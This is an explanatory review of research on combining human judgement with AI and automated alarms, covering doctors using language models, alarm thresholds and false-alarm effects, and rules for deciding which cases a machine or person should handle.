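The radiologists had read about how the AI worked and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% described it as inaccurate. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. Their errors therefore don't seem to come from ignorance of the system or lack of effort. Results also varied among the radiologists, with 48% becoming more accurate with the AI.

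### The record of older systems

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems were older than the language models that professionals now use.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is demanding, because an organisation has to test both alone before it knows which is better.

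| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks was based on only 34 comparisons and was not statistically significant, but it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks.

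Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI's advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Underweighting the AI's advice could produce the same pattern even if people were all equally good at that judgement. Someone who gives every AI a little weight will gain from a weak one but do worse than a strong one would alone, as the participants in the dot experiments did.

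Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence had no significant effect on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to show a benefit.

Results also varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues couldn't explain most of the variation. The average is more useful as evidence that combining people and AI can fail than as a prediction for any particular system.

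### Doctors with language models

Recent trials suggest that language models can help doctors considerably, but they don't show that doctors with a model do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for medical second opinions, summarises three randomised trials. In the earliest, by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to OpenAI's GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) showed doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

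The gain can be large when doctors lack specialised knowledge. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either internet search alone or internet search with RaDaR, a model trained on rare diseases. Each physician had five cases to diagnose, and 76 completed the trial. RaDaR improved their accuracy by 21 percentage points over internet search alone. This result doesn't show whether physicians using RaDaR were more accurate than RaDaR by itself.

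Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions. After giving a first answer, the physicians saw the answer and sources from CORA, a system using Meta's language model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answer. The study was not a randomised trial, and part of the improvement in accuracy could have come from thinking about each question a second time.

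The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But the study's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by copying its answers.

Chanda and colleagues emphasise a different danger. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought at least one source supported CORA gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Those who saw no support did so in 2 of 25. Judged by outcomes, the sources misled them, but the assessment changes if one asks which policy was best given what the physicians could see.

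| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Only CORA was right | Only the physician's first answer was right | Physician's final answer was right | Right if the physician had copied CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports its answer | 121 | 23 | 101 of 144 | 121 of 144 |
| None supports its answer | 50 | 25 | 40 of 75 | 50 of 75 |

In these cases, CORA was right about five times as often as the physician when a source seemed to support it. If all errors are equally bad, physicians should then have overruled it only if they had strong evidence of their own. Even when no source seemed to support CORA, it was right twice as often as the physician, so physicians' distrust of unsupported answers also lowered their accuracy. They might have done better than CORA by using their own confidence to decide when to overrule it, but they overruled it too often and in the wrong cases.

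As models get better, physicians will find it harder to improve on their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 93% of 2,207 questions from the collection that the study sampled, without looking up any sources. Physicians would have to overrule such a model much more selectively to improve its answers.

### Too little trust or too much?

Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm, particularly after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists' underweighting of machine advice with the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015. People also followed advice less than they should have in the dot experiments and the dermatology study.

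The flight simulations seem to show the opposite, but the students in them underestimated their aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced 81%. They could distrust it in general and still follow it at a particular moment, because checking it meant diverting attention from the joystick task.

The difference may be due to how much effort people need to get their own evidence. Radiologists and the people judging dots had already looked at the image, and they gave the machine too little weight. The students had to look at another part of the screen, and often didn't. No experiment described here varied only this effort, so the explanation remains a guess.

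People can also follow bad advice despite being cautious. According to *AI Consilium*, a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and that visual explanations didn't prevent this. Persuading people to trust machines more would reduce some of these errors and worsen others. Measuring discrimination loss separately shows whether people need a different level of trust or better information about individual cases.

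### What laboratory tasks leave out

Critics can object that experiments remove the main reason for keeping a person involved, which is that the person may know something the machine doesn't. A doctor may have spoken to the patient, and an operator may know that somebody repaired the pump yesterday. If an experiment gives the person and the machine the same written case, the person has no such knowledge to contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks researchers choose may not represent practice. Their analysis also excludes tasks that people and AI can do only together.

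The radiology experiment tested part of this objection by giving some radiologists a clinical history that the AI didn't have. The history reduced their average error by 4%, but it didn't make the AI's predictions significantly more useful to them. Radiologists with private information still had to combine it correctly with the AI's prediction.

The radiologists still lacked much of the information they might have at work. They couldn't call the treating doctor, and none of the patients had earlier X-rays for comparison. An experiment with a few dozen cases per person is also unlikely to include many facts like Meehl's broken leg, which are rare but decisive. We can therefore learn more from these results about how people combine ordinary evidence than about how often they catch an unusual mistake.

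Written cases also make "AI alone" look more independent than it is, because someone has already examined the patient and decided what to record. When Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR full records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, its list of five possible diagnoses included the right one in 67% of cases. The figure fell to 35% when they gave it only a standardised list of the patient's signs and symptoms, which means that much of its accuracy came from information in the doctors' own notes.

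## Where should an alarm's threshold be set when a person responds to it?

An alarm sounds when a measurement, such as a pump's vibration, passes a threshold that the alarm's designer has chosen. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Only a better detector can improve one rate without making the other worse.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four settings of a simulated alarm. The alarm distinguished real events from harmless ones about equally well at every setting, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that would be true at two base rates.

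| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms if 2% of cases are real | True alarms if half of cases are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15% | 11% | 86% |
| 85% | 10% | 15% | 89% |
| 75% | 5% | 23% | 94% |
| 67% | 3% | 31% | 96% |

With a base rate of 2%, even the strictest setting produces mostly false alarms. Healthy cases are 49 times as common as faults, so the false-alarm rate must be less than a 49th of the hit rate for most alarms to be true. If a fault occurred on one shift in 1,000, an alarm with a 90% hit rate would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1% to be right most of the time. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds give mostly false warnings when the danger is rare enough.

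A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't mean the designer chose the wrong threshold, since the plant's operator should obey every alarm even though most are false. CASRA (2021), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, notes that designers usually prioritize avoiding misses and accept more false alarms in return.

### The best setting depends on what happens after the alarm

The alarm threshold that would be best if the machine worked alone is generally not the best one when a person investigates the alarms, as Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed in *Systems with Human Monitors*. Designers commonly choose the threshold that gives the best hit rate and false-alarm rate for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods instead modelled the machine and the person as two imperfect detectors whose errors are partly correlated. After an alarm, the person examines the evidence, confirms or rejects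 the machine's decision, and acts. How well the two perform together depends heavily on how the person's way of monitoring interacts with the machine's threshold, so they recommend considering the operator's workload when choosing the threshold.

Suppose the plant's alarm has two possible settings. Setting A is the one used so far. Setting B has a lower threshold, which gives it the same error rates as the rival alarm that catches 99% of faults. After an alarm, the operator can check the unit at a cost of 1. As before, the check finds 95% of faults and falsely indicates a fault in 10% of healthy units, and its errors are independent of the alarm's.

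| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Shifts with an alarm | 6.7% | 21.6% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 27% | 9% |
| Expected loss if every alarm triggers a shutdown | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| Expected loss if the operator checks every alarm | 0.67 | 0.64 |

If every alarm shuts the unit down, A is much better. If the operator checks each alarm first, B is slightly better.

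B's extra alarms show why. In 10,000 shifts, B sounds on 18 more faults than A and on 1,470 more healthy units. Shutting down for all of these would avoid losses of 3,420 from missed faults but cost 14,700 in needless shutdowns. Checking them instead costs 1,488, plus 1,470 for needless shutdowns caused by the check's own false alarms. The check catches about 17 of the 18 faults, which saves 3,249. The net gain is about 290, or 0.03 per shift.

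The same reasoning gives a general rule for when the alarm should sound. If the chance of a fault is p, running on without a check has an expected loss of 190p. Checking costs 1, misses 5% of faults and stops 10% of healthy units, so its expected loss is

1 + 0.05 × 190p + 0.10 × 10(1 − p) = 2 + 8.5p

Checking is better when the chance of a fault, p, is above 1.1%, so an alarm that prompts a check should sound whenever p is above that level. An alarm that shuts down the unit should sound only when p is above 5%.

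This result holds only if checking adds little loss of its own. If each check adds a loss of more than about 1.2, perhaps because the operator has to leave other work, A becomes the better setting again. The result also depends on the check catching false alarms. If whatever causes them also misleads the operator, so that the check is positive for half of them, the expected loss is 0.86 with A and 1.42 with B.

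The expected loss also depends on whether the operator responds. If the operator ignores one B alarm in ten, B's expected loss rises from 0.64 to 0.95, because each ignored alarm has a 9% chance of being a fault with a loss of 190. Ignoring one A alarm in ten would do about as much harm, raising A's expected loss to 0.98. The choice therefore depends on whether the lower threshold makes the operator ignore alarms more often. An increase of about one percentage point would cancel B's advantage.

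### How people respond to alarms and to silence

People respond less readily when fewer alarms are true, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues, participants worked on a tracking task and earned bonuses or paid penalties based on how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded to warnings. They responded quickly when most warnings were true and slowly when few were. When the share of true warnings was in between, their response times fell into a fast group and a slow group.

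Participants' slow responses were part of strategies close to the best possible for the experiment's bonuses and penalties, since answering a warning that was probably false took attention away from a task they were also paid for. In the plant, ignoring a B alarm has an expected loss of 17.4, compared with 2.8 for checking it, so the company would want the operator to check every time. But an operator whose managers judge them mainly on other work could have good reasons of their own to ignore some alarms.

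*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Joachim Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes two ways people respond to a warning system. *Compliance* is the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and *reliance* is the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. Because Guo and colleagues use "reliance" for going with the machine in a disagreement, *trust in silence* is a clearer name for the second.

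An ideal operator decides how to respond to an alarm based on the share of alarms that are true, and whether to check the gauges during silence based on the share of silent periods that are free of faults. In the plant, the chance of a fault during silence is 0.2% with setting A and 0.03% with setting B. Both are below the 1.1% that would justify a check, so the operator can safely attend to other work.

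Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing a second task. When the share of alarms that were true was 10 percentage points higher, people were about 7 points more likely to obey an alarm without checking and about 5 points less likely to check it. When the share of silences that were correct was 10 points higher, people were about 9 points more likely to accept silence without checking and about 9 points less likely to check. The estimates of how often people checked come from only three studies of alarms and two of silence.

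Being able to check an alarm seems to weaken the cry-wolf effect. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), who simulated the control room of a chemical plant and varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. Participants ignored many alarms when few were true and they had no way to check them. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but they began to ignore alarms again when the researchers made their other task more demanding.

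Zuniga and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect. Sixty students steered a simulated drill and earned extra points for noticing when a cart in a hidden window was full. An alarm signaled when to look, and looking took one click. They answered about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between the four settings. The researchers suspected that participants had little reason to ignore alarms because looking took so little effort. Most alarms were also true, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if nine in ten were false.

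### Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

If people responded to alarms and silence as an ideal operator does, false alarms would reduce only their compliance with alarms, and misses would reduce only their trust in silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge's value left the safe range, which happened on half of the trials.

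One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials, and each group knew which kind of error to expect. Over 80 trials, one aid signaled all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
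| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to respond to a failure, in seconds | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

For an ideal reasoner, the two imperfect aids would have been equally useful, because each made the answer certain on eight trials and left the odds close to even on the other 72. Yet people with the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures less accurately than those with the other aid and took about a second longer to respond. They also did worse than people with no aid.

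People whose aid gave false alarms had good reason to hesitate after an alarm, since 44% of alarms were false. But they also tracked the target less well than people with the perfect aid when their own aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure and they had no need to watch the gauge. Misses didn't slow people's responses to true alarms. Dixon and colleagues concluded that both kinds of error reduce trust in the aid's silence, but only false alarms also reduce compliance with its alarms.

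The paper offers several possible explanations. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may lower people's opinion of the whole aid. People may also check the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm more quickly, although their slow responses are evidence against this. More simply, the sounds themselves may have been disruptive. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials and the other on only eight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false alarms from that of frequent interruptions.

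A later experiment found that false alarms did no more harm than misses. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias…*, had people screen simulated baggage, with or without an aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. They also tested whether people prefer an aid that shares their own bias, using a points system that encouraged some participants to report threats readily and others to be more cautious. Participants showed no such preference. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018), a thesis that includes this experiment, suggests that the earlier effect may be less robust than it seemed. But the baggage aid was right 95% of the time, so participants met few errors of either kind. False alarms might still do more harm than misses when they are as common as they were for Dixon's students.

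In a third case, results were better with an alarm that gave more false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to perform a tracking task while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. For the first 12 pilots, an on-off alert produced ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 events. For another 12, the researchers lowered the alert's threshold, and it produced 16 false alarms and four misses.

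The second group detected conflicts much more accurately, with a sensitivity of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and their average tracking error was about 11% lower. The alert missed fewer conflicts, so these pilots may have spent less time watching for unannounced ones. But Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain the large improvement in detection, and the comparison is between two small groups in separate experiments.

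About 70% of the alerts in the second group were true, compared with 56% for Dixon's false-alarm-prone aid and 9% for setting B. Conflicts made up about half of all events, far more than any real pilot would meet. Wickens and Colcombe therefore warn that a low threshold may not work as well for very rare events, because the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger.

How many false alarms a designer should accept to prevent one miss also depends on the costs, so none of these experiments settles it. In the plant, a missed fault costs 19 times as much as a needless shutdown, so B could still be the better setting even if a false alarm damaged the operator's trust somewhat more than a miss did.

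### How reliable does an aid have to be?

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon looked for the point at which an imperfect aid stops helping. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid by whether the aid had made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither. They then fitted a line relating these scores to the share of cases in which the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

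Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero, where an aid neither helps nor hurts, at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues would have had no crossing point to estimate. The share of alarms that were true didn't reliably predict whether an aid helped.

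Even a precise crossing point would be a poor guide to setting a threshold, because the share of correct answers depends on the base rate and gives misses and false alarms the same weight. In the plant, setting A is right on 95% of shifts and setting B on 80%, but an alarm that never sounded would be right on 98%. This share also depends on which silences count as correct. Rein and colleagues found that an air traffic conflict detector scored above their 65% line when they counted every aircraft pair it had correctly left alone, and below it when they counted none.

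### Alarms with more than two levels

An alarm can also show how strong its evidence is, for example with an amber light for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault. In the plant, an extra level could signal when the operator should shut down without checking first. When the chance of a fault, p, is above 43%, shutting down immediately has a lower expected loss, 10(1 − p), than checking. The ideal alarm would therefore be silent when p is below 1.1%, signal a check between 1.1% and 43%, and signal an immediate shutdown above 43%.

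Extra alarm levels don't help an ideal operator if they all lead to the same action. Suppose the designer combines the two settings, with a red light for readings that pass both thresholds and an amber light for those that pass only B's. Red means a 27% chance of a fault and amber means 1.2%. Both fall in the range where the operator should check, so an operator who responds perfectly does no better than with B alone.

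The colours would still help an operator who can't answer every alarm. When the operator ignored one B alarm in ten at random, the expected loss was 0.95. It stays at about 0.64 if the operator ignores the same number of alarms but only amber ones.

Experiments haven't consistently found such benefits. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alarms helped people monitor when their other task was difficult, and a 2002 experiment in which graded alarms improved accuracy at a visual search with no second task. But when Wickens and Colcombe gave their own pilots a middle level of alert, it brought no general benefit. It made tracking slightly worse in the first group, and it made pilots in the second group less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was hard. A middle level gives people more information but also another signal to interpret while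 they are busy.

In another simulated chemical plant, 60 students had to decide whether to repair containers that an alarm said were faulty, with no way to check. They lost the same number of points for either kind of error, and 30% of containers were faulty. Each student had one of four alarms:

- An on-off alarm with a low threshold, which was right 43% of the times it sounded
- A three-level alarm that divided these alerts into warnings (29% true) and alarms (88% true)
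- A four-level alarm that also divided the warnings into weak ones (18% true) and strong ones (50% true)
- An on-off alarm with a higher threshold, which was right 69% of the times it sounded

Students using the last alarm missed the fewest faults because they obeyed it every time, even though the alarm itself missed more faults than the others. Students with the low-threshold alarm ignored many of its alerts. The four-level alarm led to better decisions than the low-threshold one, mostly because students ignored the weak warnings, but the three-level alarm was not significantly better.

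The points system explains much of this result, so it doesn't support strict thresholds in general. With equal penalties for misses and false alarms, the decision threshold is 50%, and an ideal student would have ignored the low-threshold alarm. The higher threshold suited the students' penalties, but the plant's alarm would need a much lower one, because a miss there does much more harm than a false alarm.

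### What the designer needs to know

For an alarm that prompts a check, the plant example leads to a formula for the expected loss per shift:

M × b × (1 − r × h₁ × h₂) + F × (1 − b) × r × f₁ × f₂ + k × r × [b × h₁ + (1 − b) × f₁]

M and F are the losses from a miss and a needless shutdown, b is the base rate, and k is the loss from a check. The alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate are h₁ and f₁, and r is the share of alarms that the operator answers. The three terms are, in order, the losses from missed faults, needless shutdowns and checks.

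The check's hit rate and false-alarm rate, h₂ and f₂, must be measured in cases where the alarm has sounded, since the same conditions may cause both the alarm and the operator to err. Both rates may also change with the threshold, because at a lower threshold the alarm also sounds for fainter signs of trouble, which the operator may find harder to judge.

A designer can calculate this loss for each threshold and choose the threshold that minimizes it, but r is hard to know in advance. It depends on the share of alarms that are true, the effort of checking and the operator's other work, and it changes with the threshold. Laboratory estimates may be too optimistic, since real events made up 30% to 50% of cases in several of these experiments and may be far rarer at work. The designer would have to test each threshold with real operators at a realistic workload and count how many alarms they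 answer. In the plant, the trial would have to be large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point.

The formula also leaves out how operators behave when the alarm is silent. If an alarm misses too many faults, operators may keep watching the gauges themselves and neglect other work, as the student pilots seem to have done. So the trial should also measure how well operators do their other tasks when no alarm is sounding.

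## Which cases should the machine decide, and which the person?

The simplest approach is to assign every case to either the person or the machine. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a test for choosing which of them should detect failures. The designer calculates the expected value of using each one from its miss and false-alarm rates, the base rate of failures, and the gains from right decisions and losses from wrong ones. The job should go to whichever has the higher expected value.

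In the plant, the alarm alone loses 0.87 per shift and the operator's check alone loses 1.17, ignoring the operator's time. The alarm should therefore get the job. But the check catches more faults (95% instead of 90%) and stops more healthy units (10% instead of 5%), so the answer depends on the costs. The person is the better choice when

base rate × M × (person's hit rate − machine's hit rate) > (1 − base rate) × F × (person's false-alarm rate − machine's false-alarm rate)

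The left side is 0.02 × M × 0.05, or 0.001 × M, and the right side is 0.98 × 10 × 0.05, or 0.49. The operator therefore becomes the better choice once a miss costs more than 490. If each check also takes time worth 1, that threshold rises to 1,490.

Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, point out that this test counts only accuracy, although speed can matter just as much. They cite a related analysis by Inagaki (1999) for emergencies such as an engine failure just before an aircraft reaches the speed at which the pilot must commit to taking off. Slowness can be treated as a lower hit rate. If one fault in ten wrecks the unit before the operator finishes the check, the check catches only 85.5% of faults in time. It would then be worse than the alarm on both kinds of error, so the alarm would be the better choice however the errors were weighted.

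Leaving every decision to the machine or to the operator also wastes the other's information. Using the alarm and the check together results in a loss of only 0.60 per shift, and the operator needs to check only after an alarm, because neither result of the check would justify a shutdown when the alarm is silent. The machine can decide alone on the silent shifts, which are 93% of the total, and send only the alarms to the operator. This is *selective automation*, in which the machine decides some cases alone and a person decides the rest.

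### Sending the right cases to the person

A machine with a *reject option* hands over cases where its prediction is too uncertain. If the loss is 1 for an error and c for handing over a case, the machine should hand over a case whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c.

This rule does not account for how well the person will do. Suppose the machine is 80% sure of its answer in two kinds of cases, and the person would be right 95% of the time in the first kind and 60% in the second. A reject option treats both kinds alike, but only the first is worth handing over to the person.

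Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed methods that account for this difference, known as *learning to defer*. The aim is to minimise the loss of the person and machine as a whole, so a case should go to the person when

person's expected loss on the case + cost of the person's time < machine's expected loss on the case

The designer estimates the person's loss from records of past decisions. The designer can also train the machine and the rule for handing over cases together. The machine can then specialise in the cases it will decide, since it doesn't need to be accurate on the rest.

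*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) points out that such methods treat a person's accuracy on a case as fixed, whatever other cases the person receives. But people may change their beliefs or effort when a machine starts filtering their work.

In the plant, this mistake can reverse the choice of system. The operator who judges a bearing by ear, with a sensitivity of 2, catches 70% of faults and shuts down 7% of healthy units when working alone on every shift. A designer who assumed the same rates after an alarm would predict a loss of 1.44 per shift if the operator decided after each alarm and the machine decided on shifts without one. That is worse than obeying every alarm, so the designer would leave the operator out.

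But an operator who receives only alarms should know that 27% of these units are faulty, instead of 2%, and lower the cut-off for shutting down. With the same hearing and the best cut-off, the operator would catch 98% of the faults among the alarms and shut down 49% of the healthy units among them. The loss would be 0.70 per shift, compared with 0.87 from obeying every alarm.

### One curve for deciding what to automate

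Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose a way to decide which cases to automate without modeling how people think. This account follows the August 2026 version of their paper. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment, in which doctors often did worse than the AI advising them.

Suppose each case needs a yes/no answer, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the AI reports a calibrated probability x that the answer is yes. Let V(x) be the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing x. V(x) reflects everything that affects the person's accuracy, such as their own evidence, their biases and any loss of effort.

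If the AI decides alone, it answers yes when x is above one half and no when it is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The designer should automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

For example, if x is 0.9 and people who see "90%" are right 85% of the time, the machine should decide. If x is 0.5 and people who see "50%" are right 62% of the time, the person should decide.

An ideal reasoner would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. So under this rule, automation is useful only when people use the AI's probability badly. If people's time also matters, the designer should subtract its value from V(x), and even an ideal reasoner should then leave some cases to the machine.

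The shape of the curve V also determines how much to tell the person. Suppose the AI reports one of two probabilities, but the designer shows only the average of the two. If V is convex (it curves upwards, like a U), people will be less accurate on average than if they saw each probability, so the designer should always show the exact figure. If V bends the other way somewhere, a vaguer message can be better. This could happen if people stop making an effort when the AI sounds confident. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people did better with a less precise AI.

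### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements in the collection were true. Each participant judged 30 statements and, for each one, saw the probability that it was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities against the correct answers and explained this to participants. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned after every statement whether they had been right.

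People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always copying the AI. But the difference was much larger in some cases. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it.

The estimated curve was also roughly convex. People who saw "24%" were right about 73% of the time, and those who saw "81%" were right about 79% of the time. If the designer combined equal numbers of these cases into one message of about 52%, accuracy would fall from 76% to about 63%.

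The researchers then used the curve to predict how five policies would perform, and tested them on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and know only the share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
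| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. For the policy in which people decided everything and saw the exact probability, the prediction was just the accuracy in the first stage. The researchers made the other predictions before anyone had tried those policies, so the close match is good evidence for the method.

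Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, and people decide the rest, raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people the AI's probability in every case. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything, so people improved accuracy by taking over the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's probability in those cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, so combining their judgement with the AI's added little, if anything.

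Selective automation also saved people time. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest with its probability shown, they spent 55% less time in total than if they had judged every statement. When they didn't see its probability, they spent 64% less.

A more elaborate way of combining the participants' judgments with the AI's would have added little accuracy. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of their reported probabilities would have been 75.3% accurate. Selective automation reached 74.9% without asking people for a probability before the machine decided. This comparison does not cover a longer discussion between the person and the AI, which might give each of them new information.

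### Overconfidence or distrust of the AI?

People may have done worse than the AI on its confident cases because they gave too little weight to its probability or too much to their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing participants who saw the AI's probabilities with those who didn't.

Overconfidence explained most of the loss in accuracy. First-stage participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. According to the fitted model, perfect reasoning would raise accuracy by 2.2 points, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise it by 1.7, and correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

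In a simpler version of the model, which adds up evidence in log odds, participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, where an ideal reasoner with independent evidence would give each a weight of 1. Suppose true and false are equally likely at first, the AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and the person's own evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1. The correct probability of "true" is 57%, but the participants' weights reduce it to 34%, so the person overrules the AI. Raising the AI's weight alone to 1 would increase the figure only to 41%, and the person would still overrule it.

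The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's evidence far too little weight but didn't overweight their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on one experiment with professionals and one with amateurs. If it is right, amateurs would benefit most from learning how often they are wrong, and professionals from learning how often the AI is right.

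Participants also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when the AI gave it 50%. Overall, this lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by only about 0.1 points. The loss was mostly limited to statements that the AI rated as probably false, and it was 2.7 points when the AI's probability was below 25%.

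### When the curve is misleading

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or how the designer words the message. People can be biased or lazy without violating this assumption, as long as their biases and effort depend only on the probability.

The assumption usually fails if the person and the AI share evidence. Suppose, at the extreme, that they have exactly the same evidence. If the AI reports 50% because the evidence is evenly balanced, the person can only guess. But suppose the designer shows "50%" because it is the average over many cases, and the evidence proves the statement true in half of them and false in the other half. The person will then be right every time, despite seeing the same message.

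In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided probabilities correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones). Even so, participants who didn't see the AI's probabilities did 1.6 points better than the curve predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people.

The problem could be much worse in radiology, where the doctor and the AI look at the same image. A hospital could still measure how accurate its doctors are at each probability the AI reports, and automate the cases where they do worse than the AI. Those measurements would be less reliable for predicting how doctors would do with vaguer messages or no prediction at all, so the hospital would have to test those policies directly.

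A working system also needs to keep measuring the curve. If the machine decides every case it is confident about, nobody finds out whether people have become better at those cases or the machine has become worse. Sending a small random sample of them to people would show this with little extra work, as long as somebody later establishes the correct answers.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

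V describes people, so the designer can combine it with a new AI's probabilities to estimate how the best division of work would change. Agarwal and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o without web search | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
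| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under selective automation | 45.5% | 13.9% |

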